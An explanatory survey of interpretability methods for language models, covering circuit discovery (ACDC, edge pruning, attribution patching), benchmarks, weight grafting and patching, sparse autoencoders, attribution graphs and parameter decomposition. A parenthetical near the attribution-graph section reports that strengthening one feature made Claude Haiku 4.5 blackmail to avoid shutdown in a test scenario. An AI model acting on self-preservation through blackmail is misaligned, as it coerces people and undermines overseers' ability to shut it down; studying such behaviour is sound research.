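Faithfulness can't detect a missing second route. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and the circuit includes only one. The circuit works perfectly, but if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to *every* removal. For each subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

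incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

The scores in the previous section used one choice of K, the three name movers. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. When they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to K, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is incomplete by their standard. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and it isn't clear what the circuit is missing.

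Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads whose removal makes v matter:

minimality = | F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |

Letting the researcher choose a different K for every head is lenient, but a stricter rule would exclude any head with a substitute. All 26 heads passed, though for two of the backups the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference. One name mover passed even though removing it, with the other two already gone, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The test uses only the size of the change, so a head that lowers the logit difference passes as easily as one that raises it.

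Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. But it was the worse explanation, because random removals and removals of whole groups showed that it was incomplete. The same tests had not shown this for the larger circuit.

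### Pruning connections automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the patching in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole network as a graph, in which the components are nodes and the connections between them are edges. It then works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H the current graph and H′ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

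D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ

D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less well.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit contained all five types of component they had described.

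On other tasks, ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. The order in which it tested the edges changed the outcome in one case, and the choice of score changed it in several. On the Mary and John task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score doesn't count as a loss. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also point out that agreement with earlier circuits is an unreliable standard, because the people who traced those circuits probably included some edges that don't matter and missed some that do.

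### Why the size of a circuit is an upper bound

ACDC is a greedy search, so it makes the best-looking choice at each step and never goes back. If it ends with 68 edges that reproduce the behaviour well enough, the smallest sufficient set has at most 68 edges but could have far fewer.

Suppose a model can reach an answer by a short route with one edge or by a long route with three. If the search tests the short route first, it deletes that edge, because the long route still works. The model then needs all three edges of the long route, so the search keeps them. The final circuit is three times as large as it needs to be, even though none of its edges can be removed without harm. If the search had started with the long route, it would have ended with one edge.

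Researchers can't test every subset of components, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Even the upper bound holds only for the chosen prompts, score, replacement values and tolerance. The count also excludes anything the researcher never tried to remove, such as the MLP layers in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Choosing all the edges together avoids the dependence on order. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that gives each edge an adjustable weight, or mask, and uses gradient descent to find a small set of edges that still matches the model. The method recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly and also ran on a model with 13 billion parameters. Perfect recovery there is weak evidence about trained models, because most compiled transformers have almost no interaction between their parts. Gradient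 descent can also settle on a set that isn't the smallest, so the size of the circuit it finds is again only an upper bound on the smallest possible size.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation tells us how much the score would change if the activation changed slightly. Multiplying this by the actual change between the two prompts gives an estimate of the patching effect. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

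effect ≈ (u on the corrupted prompt − u on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input)

This version, called edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge in the model using two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). The paper's main concern is that a linear estimate can miss important interactions between components.

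Attribution patching assumes that the score changes at the same rate all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 5, then stays flat, and the activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the activation lowers the score by 5. But the gradient at 10 is 0, so attribution patching estimates that patching has no effect.

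The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, corrects this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of −10 gives −5, the right answer.

In its common form, the method moves the whole prompt step by step from clean to corrupted, so every activation changes at once. Although it is an approximation, it can therefore find heads that substitute for each other, which exact one-at-a-time patching misses. Suppose two heads each contribute 10 and the score is their sum, again capped at 5. Patching either head alone leaves the score at 5, so exact patching gives each head an effect of 0. When both shrink to 0 together, their sum drops below 5 only in the last quarter of the way, so the average gradient is 0.25. Each head's estimated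 effect is −10 × 0.25 = −2.5, and the two add up to the true joint effect of −5. In a real network the activations don't shrink in step, so the estimates won't divide the joint effect this neatly.

### How the methods rank

To compare such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the tasks, models and corrupted prompts. The four tasks are Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and each circuit gets a faithfulness score:

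f = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. One ranking uses the average of f across sizes and favours circuits that perform the task well. The other uses the average distance between f and 1 and favours circuits that behave like the model. The two can disagree. For example, without the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues' circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, 14% above the full model's, which improves the first score but worsens the second.

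Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the two strongest attribution methods were EAP with corrupted-prompt activations and EAP-IG with the gradual change of prompt. It also gives average distances for Llama 3.1, where 0 is perfect: 0.08 for EAP with corrupted-prompt activations, 0.15 for EAP with means, and 0.41 for a method that scored whole components. Scoring edges, the connections between components, probably helps so much because a circuit of whole components has to keep or drop all of a component's connections together.

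Later entries improved on single methods by combining them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a public competition on the benchmark.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared small circuits found by two methods in models above 160 million parameters. EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%.

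The two results may not conflict. MIB averages over the proportion of edges that a circuit keeps, so circuits with at least half of the edges contribute half of each average, while those with up to 1% contribute less than 1%. A method whose circuits failed completely up to that size and worked perfectly from 2% upwards would have a distance of only 0.014. ACDC's circuit for the number task had 0.2% of the edges, a size that has little effect on the average. A good rank on MIB is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, and for someone who wants one, it makes sense to use attribution for a shortlist and exact patching for the final choice.

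### A sparse mask over an update

The same descent works for weights. A retention test keeps a block of the update that the researcher chose in advance, such as all the MLP weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, let an optimiser choose the weights instead. They call the method grafting. In the notation of the earlier sections, the grafted model is

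W₀ + γ ⊙ Δ

where the mask γ has a 1 for each weight that keeps its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that goes back to the original, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They start with the few weights that fine-tuning moved most and then adjust the mask by gradient descent so that the grafted model does well on the task.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A mask selecting at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on nearly every task. With the larger training sets, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. The learned mask did much better than masks of the same size made of random weights or of the weights that changed most during fine-tuning.

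However, the graft looks better when measured by the share of accuracy it keeps than by the share of the gain it recovers. On one of the two-sentence tasks, which has two possible answers, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, so the graft kept 96% of it. If the original model's accuracy was at the chance level of 50%, the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained, or 91%.

The few thousand weights also don't contain the skill alone. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, even a mask with 90% of the weights failed. So a graft shows that the weights are partly sufficient for the skill within a network that already has considerable language ability.

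Whether a sparse graft exists depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues got their main results with plain stochastic gradient descent. When they fine-tuned with the widely used AdamW optimizer, they found no small graft that worked well unless they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. The two methods reach similar accuracy, so the same skill can be concentrated in a few weights in one model and spread across many in another. Because the mask comes from a search for any small set of weights that works, it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model relies on exactly those weights. The grafted models were also much less overconfident than the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the rest of the update affects the model's behavior too.

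### Swapping the weights of one head or neuron

Weight Patching works with individual heads and neurons, the units that a circuit is made of. Sun and colleagues copy the weights of a single head or neuron into a general model from its instruction-tuned version, and measure how much of the tuned behaviour the general model then shows.

Since one neuron is unlikely to make a model write a whole answer in capitals, they score an internal state instead. They run the tuned model on many prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream. This gives a direction that stands for "write in capitals". They pick the layer where adding the direction to the general model does most to make it follow the instruction. The score s is the similarity between the stream at that layer and the direction, and the effect of a component c is the fraction of the gap that its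 tuned weights close:

effect(c) = [ s(general model with c's tuned weights) − s(general model) ] / [ s(tuned model) − s(general model) ]

Testing every neuron in this way took about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 days for one with 13 billion. Sun and colleagues therefore use an estimate that works like attribution patching. They multiply each weight's change by the gradient of s with respect to that weight and add up the products for each component. This took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. The estimate is good enough for a shortlist, but it is less accurate in larger models. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact top 1,000 in the smallest model, but only 53% in an 8-billion-parameter model and 49% in the largest.

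Researchers can distinguish parts that hold a skill from parts that pass it on by comparing the effects of copying weights and copying activations on the same prompt. Suppose fine-tuning changed an early neuron so that it detects the instruction, and a later head copies the neuron's signal to the end of the prompt. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model restores the behaviour, because the activation already contains the signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect, because fine-tuning didn't change them. Copying the neuron's weights restores the signal, which the original head then passes on.

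Sun and colleagues found that the activation test favoured heads in the middle layers and the weight test favoured neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists. The early neurons acted as a group. Removing a fairly small set of them made the behaviour collapse, although no single neuron was responsible for it. Neurons after the chosen layer had more additive effects and seem to turn the internal state into text. The neurons for one instruction helped most with that instruction, so there was no general set of instruction-following neurons.

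They also looked for the neurons that feed the important heads. For each of the top 20 heads, they worked out which change in the head's input would raise the score, then identified neurons whose weight changes push the input in that direction. On average, about 35% of these neurons were also on the list from Weight Patching. This overlap supports the idea that the neurons feed the heads, but the two lists aren't independent, because both were made by multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same score.

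Two choices in the method may tilt the result towards neurons. The method transfers all of a neuron's tuned weights but only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their key and value weights. It therefore misses any contribution a head makes through changes that fine-tuning made to the value weights. The six instructions were also the ones for which a reliable direction existed, so the selection may have excluded instructions that a model handles in a more scattered way.

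### Copying activations between models

Before Weight Patching, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used activations to study what fine-tuning improves. In its entity-tracking task, the prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

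Researchers used path patching to trace a circuit of 90 heads in Llama-7B, then greedily pruned it to 72 by dropping heads that contributed less than 1%. The 72 heads, with all MLP layers in place, matched the full model's accuracy. Random sets of the same size scored zero.

Prakash and colleagues tested hypotheses about what the heads do, using pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a particular answer. They learned a mask over the heads so that they could find ones that have an effect only in combination. If some heads carry the *position* of the right object, for example, copying their activations from a prompt that asks about the third box should make the model name the third object in the current prompt, however the boxes are labelled. About 70% of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups behaved this way. Another group looks up the object at that position and outputs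 it.

The same 72 heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy in the two arithmetic models. Prakash and colleagues report these results as faithfulness scores of 0.89 and 0.88 and conclude that fine-tuning mainly strengthened an existing mechanism. But most of each score reflects what Llama-7B could already do. The old circuit accounts for 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points that fine-tuning added. When Prakash and colleagues traced new circuits in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more that do the same kinds of work.

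In their last experiment, cross-model activation patching, they ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the activations of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the group that looks up the object was alone enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the group that carries the position to the end of the prompt also improved accuracy substantially.

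The look-up heads are the last heads in the circuit, so their output reflects every improvement before them, as with the final neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Fine-tuning might have improved the look-up heads' weights, or it might have left those weights the same and given the heads a clearer position signal. Swapping their weights between the two models would help show which.

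## What do learned features and weight decompositions add?

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but training doesn't ensure that each one has a single job. Suppose two neurons hold three rare features in superposition. Feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can recover each feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adding the products and setting negative totals to zero. Zeroing the first neuron erases A and leaves B and C at about 75% of their strength. Zeroing the second leaves A unchanged and cuts B and C to about 25%. Each ablation weakens B and C by the same amount, so ablating these neurons can't show which of the two a behaviour depends on.

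Attention heads have a similar problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the attention weights of a small language model into simple parts and finds that a typical part spans several heads.

Researchers look for better units in two ways. They learn features from a model's activations, or they split its weights.

### Replacing activations with features

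A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. It takes the list of numbers x, computes a strength fᵢ for every feature in a large dictionary (most strengths are zero), and rebuilds x from them:

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training makes ε small while penalising the total strength of the active features, so that few are active at once.

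A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output as a sum of features, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can add to the outputs of several later MLP layers.

The penalty can make a dictionary differ from the features the model uses. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with S" and "this is the word 'short'". On the word "short", an accurate dictionary activates both features at strength 1 and incurs a penalty of 2. If the dictionary instead adds the S direction to the "short" feature, it can leave the S feature off and rebuild the activation just as well with a penalty of 1. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a case in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, where the dictionary's feature for S-words did not activate on "short". Zeroing the feature for the word itself lowered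 the correct letter's lead over the other letters by more than 6 logits, while every other feature had an effect below 0.5. A researcher who ablated only the S feature would have concluded that the model doesn't use first letters here.

A dictionary can also split one property over many features. In GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task, one dictionary split the position of a name over at least ten features, each of which was active on a small set of prompts and had no obvious meaning. Ablating any one of these features would affect few prompts, even if the model relies heavily on position.

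### Building a graph of features

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. With transcoders, researchers build it in four steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the difference between the layer's true output and the transcoder's.
2. Run the prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they take. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of what earlier features, error terms and token embeddings add to the stream.
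3. Compute the weight of the edge between two features. This is the direction the earlier one writes, carried forward through the frozen network and multiplied by the direction the later one reads.
4. Prune the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, keeps the fewest features that hold 80% of the total influence on the output and the fewest edges that hold 98%.

Feature circuits built from sparse autoencoders work in much the same way, except that researchers usually score features and error terms with attribution patching.

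With the attention patterns frozen, the graph can show that information about one word reached another, but not why a head attended to that word.

The error terms matter more for claims of sufficiency. With all of them included, the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on the prompt. This would be true even with a dictionary of random directions, because the error terms would then contain nearly all of the original activations. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, with 3 from the features and 2 from the error terms. The complete graph reproduces all 5 points, but the features account for at most 3, and probably fewer, since later features also depend on earlier errors.

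To claim that the features are sufficient, a researcher has to remove the error terms and run the model again. Shi and colleagues report that in one such test on feature circuits, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A small average error doesn't show that the features are sufficient, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output.

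### Do the connections predict what an intervention does?

An edge is a prediction that changing one feature will change another. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested this on graphs built from 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using three kinds of dictionary. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, the researchers added one unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's input, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The edge and the effect had the same sign nearly every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Their sizes also agreed substantially.

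This is good evidence that strong edges describe real influences between features. But the test measured the input to another feature, not the model's answer, and testing the 40 strongest edges can't reveal influences that the graph leaves out.

A graph of active features can miss some influences because of how the dictionary picks its features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k features with the highest scores. If k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9, only the first two are active. If an ablation then lowers the second score by 0.5, the third feature takes its place, which the graph can't predict because it doesn't include that feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) recommends keeping the predicted score change of every later feature and then selecting the top k again. This predicted feature strengths after an intervention far better.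 But in a patching test, the more accurate strengths predicted the model's behaviour less accurately, so describing the dictionary better doesn't necessarily help predict what the model does.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tested the link to behaviour more directly. It compared two features that both respond to "green" and raise the scores of green-related words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

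Their connections explain the difference. The first feature feeds later features about naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second feeds features about web colour codes. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the model is asked for the code for green. When the researchers tried that prompt, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

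To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature, and varied the information it received. The score is

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

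A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Text, and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Text, and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Without the connections, the rankings were barely better than chance. Adding them improved the score by 0.076 or 0.091, which moves the right feature up by roughly a quarter to a third of a place in a list of four or five. The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

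The test also used average connections. The team weighted the link between two features by how often both are active across a large body of text, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. The result therefore supports the general idea that a feature's targets reveal its role, and leaves open how well the edges of a particular graph predict a particular answer. (The team also applied the method to features related to desperation. In a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, only one candidate made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail when they strengthened it. It was the one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it.)

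### Can patching a direction give a false location?

Experiments on features change an activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a direction, or a subspace of several directions, can activate a normally dormant pathway and so locate the capability in the wrong place.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 on a prompt whose answer is Rome and −1 on a prompt whose answer is Paris, but no later layer reads a. Later layers read b, and a positive b makes the model more likely to answer Rome, but b is 0 on both prompts. The model must therefore be getting its answer from somewhere else.

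A researcher searching for a direction that changes the answer when patched might find the diagonal, along which a and b increase together. The activation (a, b) is (−1, 0) on the Paris prompt and (1, 0) on the Rome prompt. Patching the Paris activation along the diagonal moves a halfway to its Rome value and raises b by the same amount, giving (0, 1). The model then answers Rome because b is positive, which it was on neither prompt. Copying the *whole* activation from the Rome prompt has no effect, because b stays at 0, but the researcher would report from the diagonal patch that this activation holds the city.

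The difference in a drives the patch, and b carries its effect. Neither does both in the normal model.

Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover explanations that most researchers would find sensible. They also argued that the illusions in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit because many useful directions include a part that doesn't affect later layers, so finding such a part isn't enough to reject a location.

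But the objections don't change the example's arithmetic, which suggests two checks. A researcher can patch the whole activation as well as the direction, and can repeat the patch using only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the example, the second check copies b from one prompt to the other, and the effect disappears. The effect would have remained if b had differed between the prompts.

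### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights, so every unit is a piece of the original network and not of a separate dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Part c measures its input's component along the direction v_c and writes that amount along the direction u_c. Δ is what the parts don't account for.

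A matrix can be written as many different sums, so the method looks for one in which each token needs only a few parts. A second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The method can turn each part down to any level between g and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays fully on. The model's output has to stay close to the original for every combination of levels. There are too many combinations to try, so a gradient search looks for the most damaging one. Bushnaq and colleagues call this adversarial ablation.

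The adversarial method is stricter than switching off everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer and another subtracts 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so an ordinary search could leave both out of the circuit. The adversarial method can switch off only the second, which gives the wrong answer the highest score, so it has to treat both parts as important.

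Bushnaq and colleagues used the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. With only the important parts on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training computation, so the decomposition still loses a good deal of predictive accuracy.

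The stricter test leads to a much larger circuit. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search found a circuit of six parts that raised this to 0.895. Two of its pathways are easy to describe. One carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb. But when the adversary could turn other parts back on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer but can't suppress the pathways that favour other words. A search that used adversarial ablation kept 150 parts, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same attack.

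The strictness of the test is partly a choice. On the full decomposition, 20 steps of adversarial search produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and 320 steps produced 40.2. Some of that divergence may come from combining tiny amounts of noise from parts that never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest demanding as much robustness as a researcher's planned ablations and edits require.

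### A layer that mostly supplies a constant

Their second example shows why removing a whole layer can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. This prediction depends on the bracket that opened three tokens before the "v", so attention must carry information about the bracket to the "v".

The graph for this prompt has three output parts in the last layer's attention at that position. Removing two of them lowers the probability only to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this third part, which has strong connections to many later parts, to a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input. They think it matters because it sets the usual size of the activations, not because it computes anything sophisticated about brackets.

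Zeroing the whole attention layer would also remove the constant, bias-like part. The prediction would presumably collapse, and the finer test suggests that most of the damage would come from losing that constant. A researcher who saw only the collapse would naturally conclude that the layer fetches the opening bracket. Mean ablation would probably preserve much of the constant.

The layer before it also has a bias-like part, but in that layer the other parts matter. Removing its attention output parts lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer the right kind. Even when the bias-like part is kept, adversarial ablation lowers the probability of ">" to below 0.001. Zeroing either attention layer might give almost the same score, although only one of them seems to supply much information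 about the bracket. This is one prompt in a small model, but it is enough to show that zeroing a whole layer isn't a reliable test of whether the layer supplies that information.

The same prompt shows how a test inside a circuit can mislead. Removing the first of the three attention layers that carry the bracket lowers the full model's probability of the answer to 0.015. In the isolated circuit, with every other part of the model switched off, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1. It falls to 0.021 only when an adversary controls the other parts. The layer looks unnecessary in the isolated circuit because the pathways that compete with the answer are also missing.

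### Redundant routes that a decomposition loses

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in Δ. For code in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation needed to fully decompose the same four-layer model.

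In a twelve-layer model, they targeted two lines of Python code that the model completes from memory, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Ablating the parts specific to one line erased that completion with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the directions that the two parts in each of two pairs write to. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method doesn't train for such swaps, so this is a stronger test of what the parts do than an ablation.

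The number of parts the targeted decomposition finds depends heavily on the chosen inputs. For these two lines in the four-layer model, it found 77 parts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same text. The targeted method can merge two mechanisms into one part if they are always active together on the chosen inputs.

A more serious problem is that a decomposition can leave out redundant mechanisms. Suppose routes A and B can each produce the answer. The method keeps A and marks B as unimportant because this needs fewer parts. The adversary can then turn B up or down but can't change A, so the model still produces the answer. Adversarial ablation therefore protects against omitting a part that cancels another, but not against omitting a substitute.

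Vigouroux and Sharkey tested weight decomposition on a toy model that copies a number. During training, they switched off each of the model's two attention layers at random 40% of the time, which forced both to learn the copying. The decomposition missed many of the attention parts. To look for similar omissions elsewhere, they ablated each part twice, once in the full model and once in the circuit alone. If the circuit leaves out a substitute for a part, ablating that part should do almost no damage in the full model and clearly more in the circuit.

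They found some parts of this kind in the CSS decomposition and none in the one for the two Python lines. They call the CSS result preliminary, and the test only works when the substitute compensates almost completely. The failure matters for anyone who wants to delete a skill from a model, because the model could still use the skill through the leftover route. Full decompositions have the same unsolved problem as the targeted method, since both follow the rule of using as few parts as possible.

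### Models with fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that its circuits become simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing models with a penalty on attention edges, the links through which a head moves information from one token to another. Each possible edge gets an on/off switch, and training turns off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention edges and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%, with only slightly higher prediction errors (about 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48).

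They then looked for circuits that explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the circuit included 61 of the 144 heads in the ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Most of those nine looked like typical copying heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across all tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

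The reduction in edges is partly a direct result of the training, which penalises these edges. The reduction in heads is more interesting, but the search may exaggerate it. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by patching them one at a time, then added them in that order until they reached 90%. This ranking undervalues heads that can replace each other, so the ordinary model may need far fewer than 61 heads.

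Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection between the features for "large" and the answer "small". In the ordinary model, it took more than forty heads to carry the same share.

These circuits show that a network of the same size can do the task with few heads, so the task doesn't require the more complicated circuits that researchers find in the original model. They may not show how the original does the task, because two models can make nearly the same predictions in different ways. The extra training started from GPT-2's weights, so the two models probably share some mechanisms, but it also rewarded the model for reorganising them. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations, even of the models they come from. They also leave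 open whether models that are sparse from the start of training, such as those OpenAI has built with sparse weights, would form different circuits.

A sparse model's circuit is therefore best used as a hypothesis about the ordinary model. To test the circuit for the copying prompt, a researcher could ablate all but the same nine heads in the original GPT-2, then repeat this with other sets of nine. If the circuit's heads did no better than the other sets, the extra training probably built a new mechanism instead of exposing an existing one.

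## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

Ablating all but nine heads in GPT-2 and comparing the output with the full model's tests faithfulness. The circuit's components still run, but they receive many of the signals that ablation replaced as input, so they may work differently than they do in the full model.

Suppose head A sends 4 when the right answer is "John" and 0 when it is "Mary", and head B always sends 3. One neuron adds the two signals and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 5, which is 2 for "John" and 0 for "Mary". Another neuron reads only A and outputs a quarter of its signal, which is 1 for "John". The full model's total for "John" is therefore 3, and two thirds of that comes from the neuron that reads both heads.

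One circuit contains A and the stronger neuron, and another contains A and the weaker neuron. If a researcher sets B to zero, the stronger neuron receives only 4 and outputs nothing, so the circuit with the weaker neuron comes closer to the full model. If the researcher instead sets B to its mean of 3, the circuit with the stronger neuron comes closer. The value that replaces B therefore determines which circuit looks better, even though B holds no information about the answer.

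Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in a circuit's inputs context distortion.

### How often does the worse circuit get the better score?

Geng and colleagues collected circuits from four search methods on four tasks that researchers had traced by hand. The tasks were the Mary and John sentences, the number task, completing acronyms, and writing the next argument name in a Python function's documentation (the docstring task). They paired circuits of equal size from the same method and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also gave the full model's answer (or, on the number task, a valid answer) more often on 100 new prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

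The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement, with the average loss of agreement in those pairs in brackets:

| Search method | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

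The losses under resampling are small. Each new prompt was run with three different replacement prompts, so on most of these tasks one point is about three answers out of 300. Some of the misranked pairs are probably circuits of nearly equal quality, misordered by sampling noise. The two measures can also disagree without any distortion, because a slight change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere flips nothing. But in a separate pool of circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing the hand-traced ones, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling had larger losses, of at least 5 points.

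A more basic objection is that the test of which circuit is better also relies on ablation. Geng and colleagues always resample the signals outside the circuit when they count its answers on new prompts. A circuit could do well because it happens to suit resampled signals, just as another could do well with zeros. Leaving the outside signals intact wouldn't solve the problem, because the test would then run the full model, and any circuit would match it every time. So when zeros and resampling rank two GPT-2 circuits differently, the experiment alone doesn't show which ranking is right.

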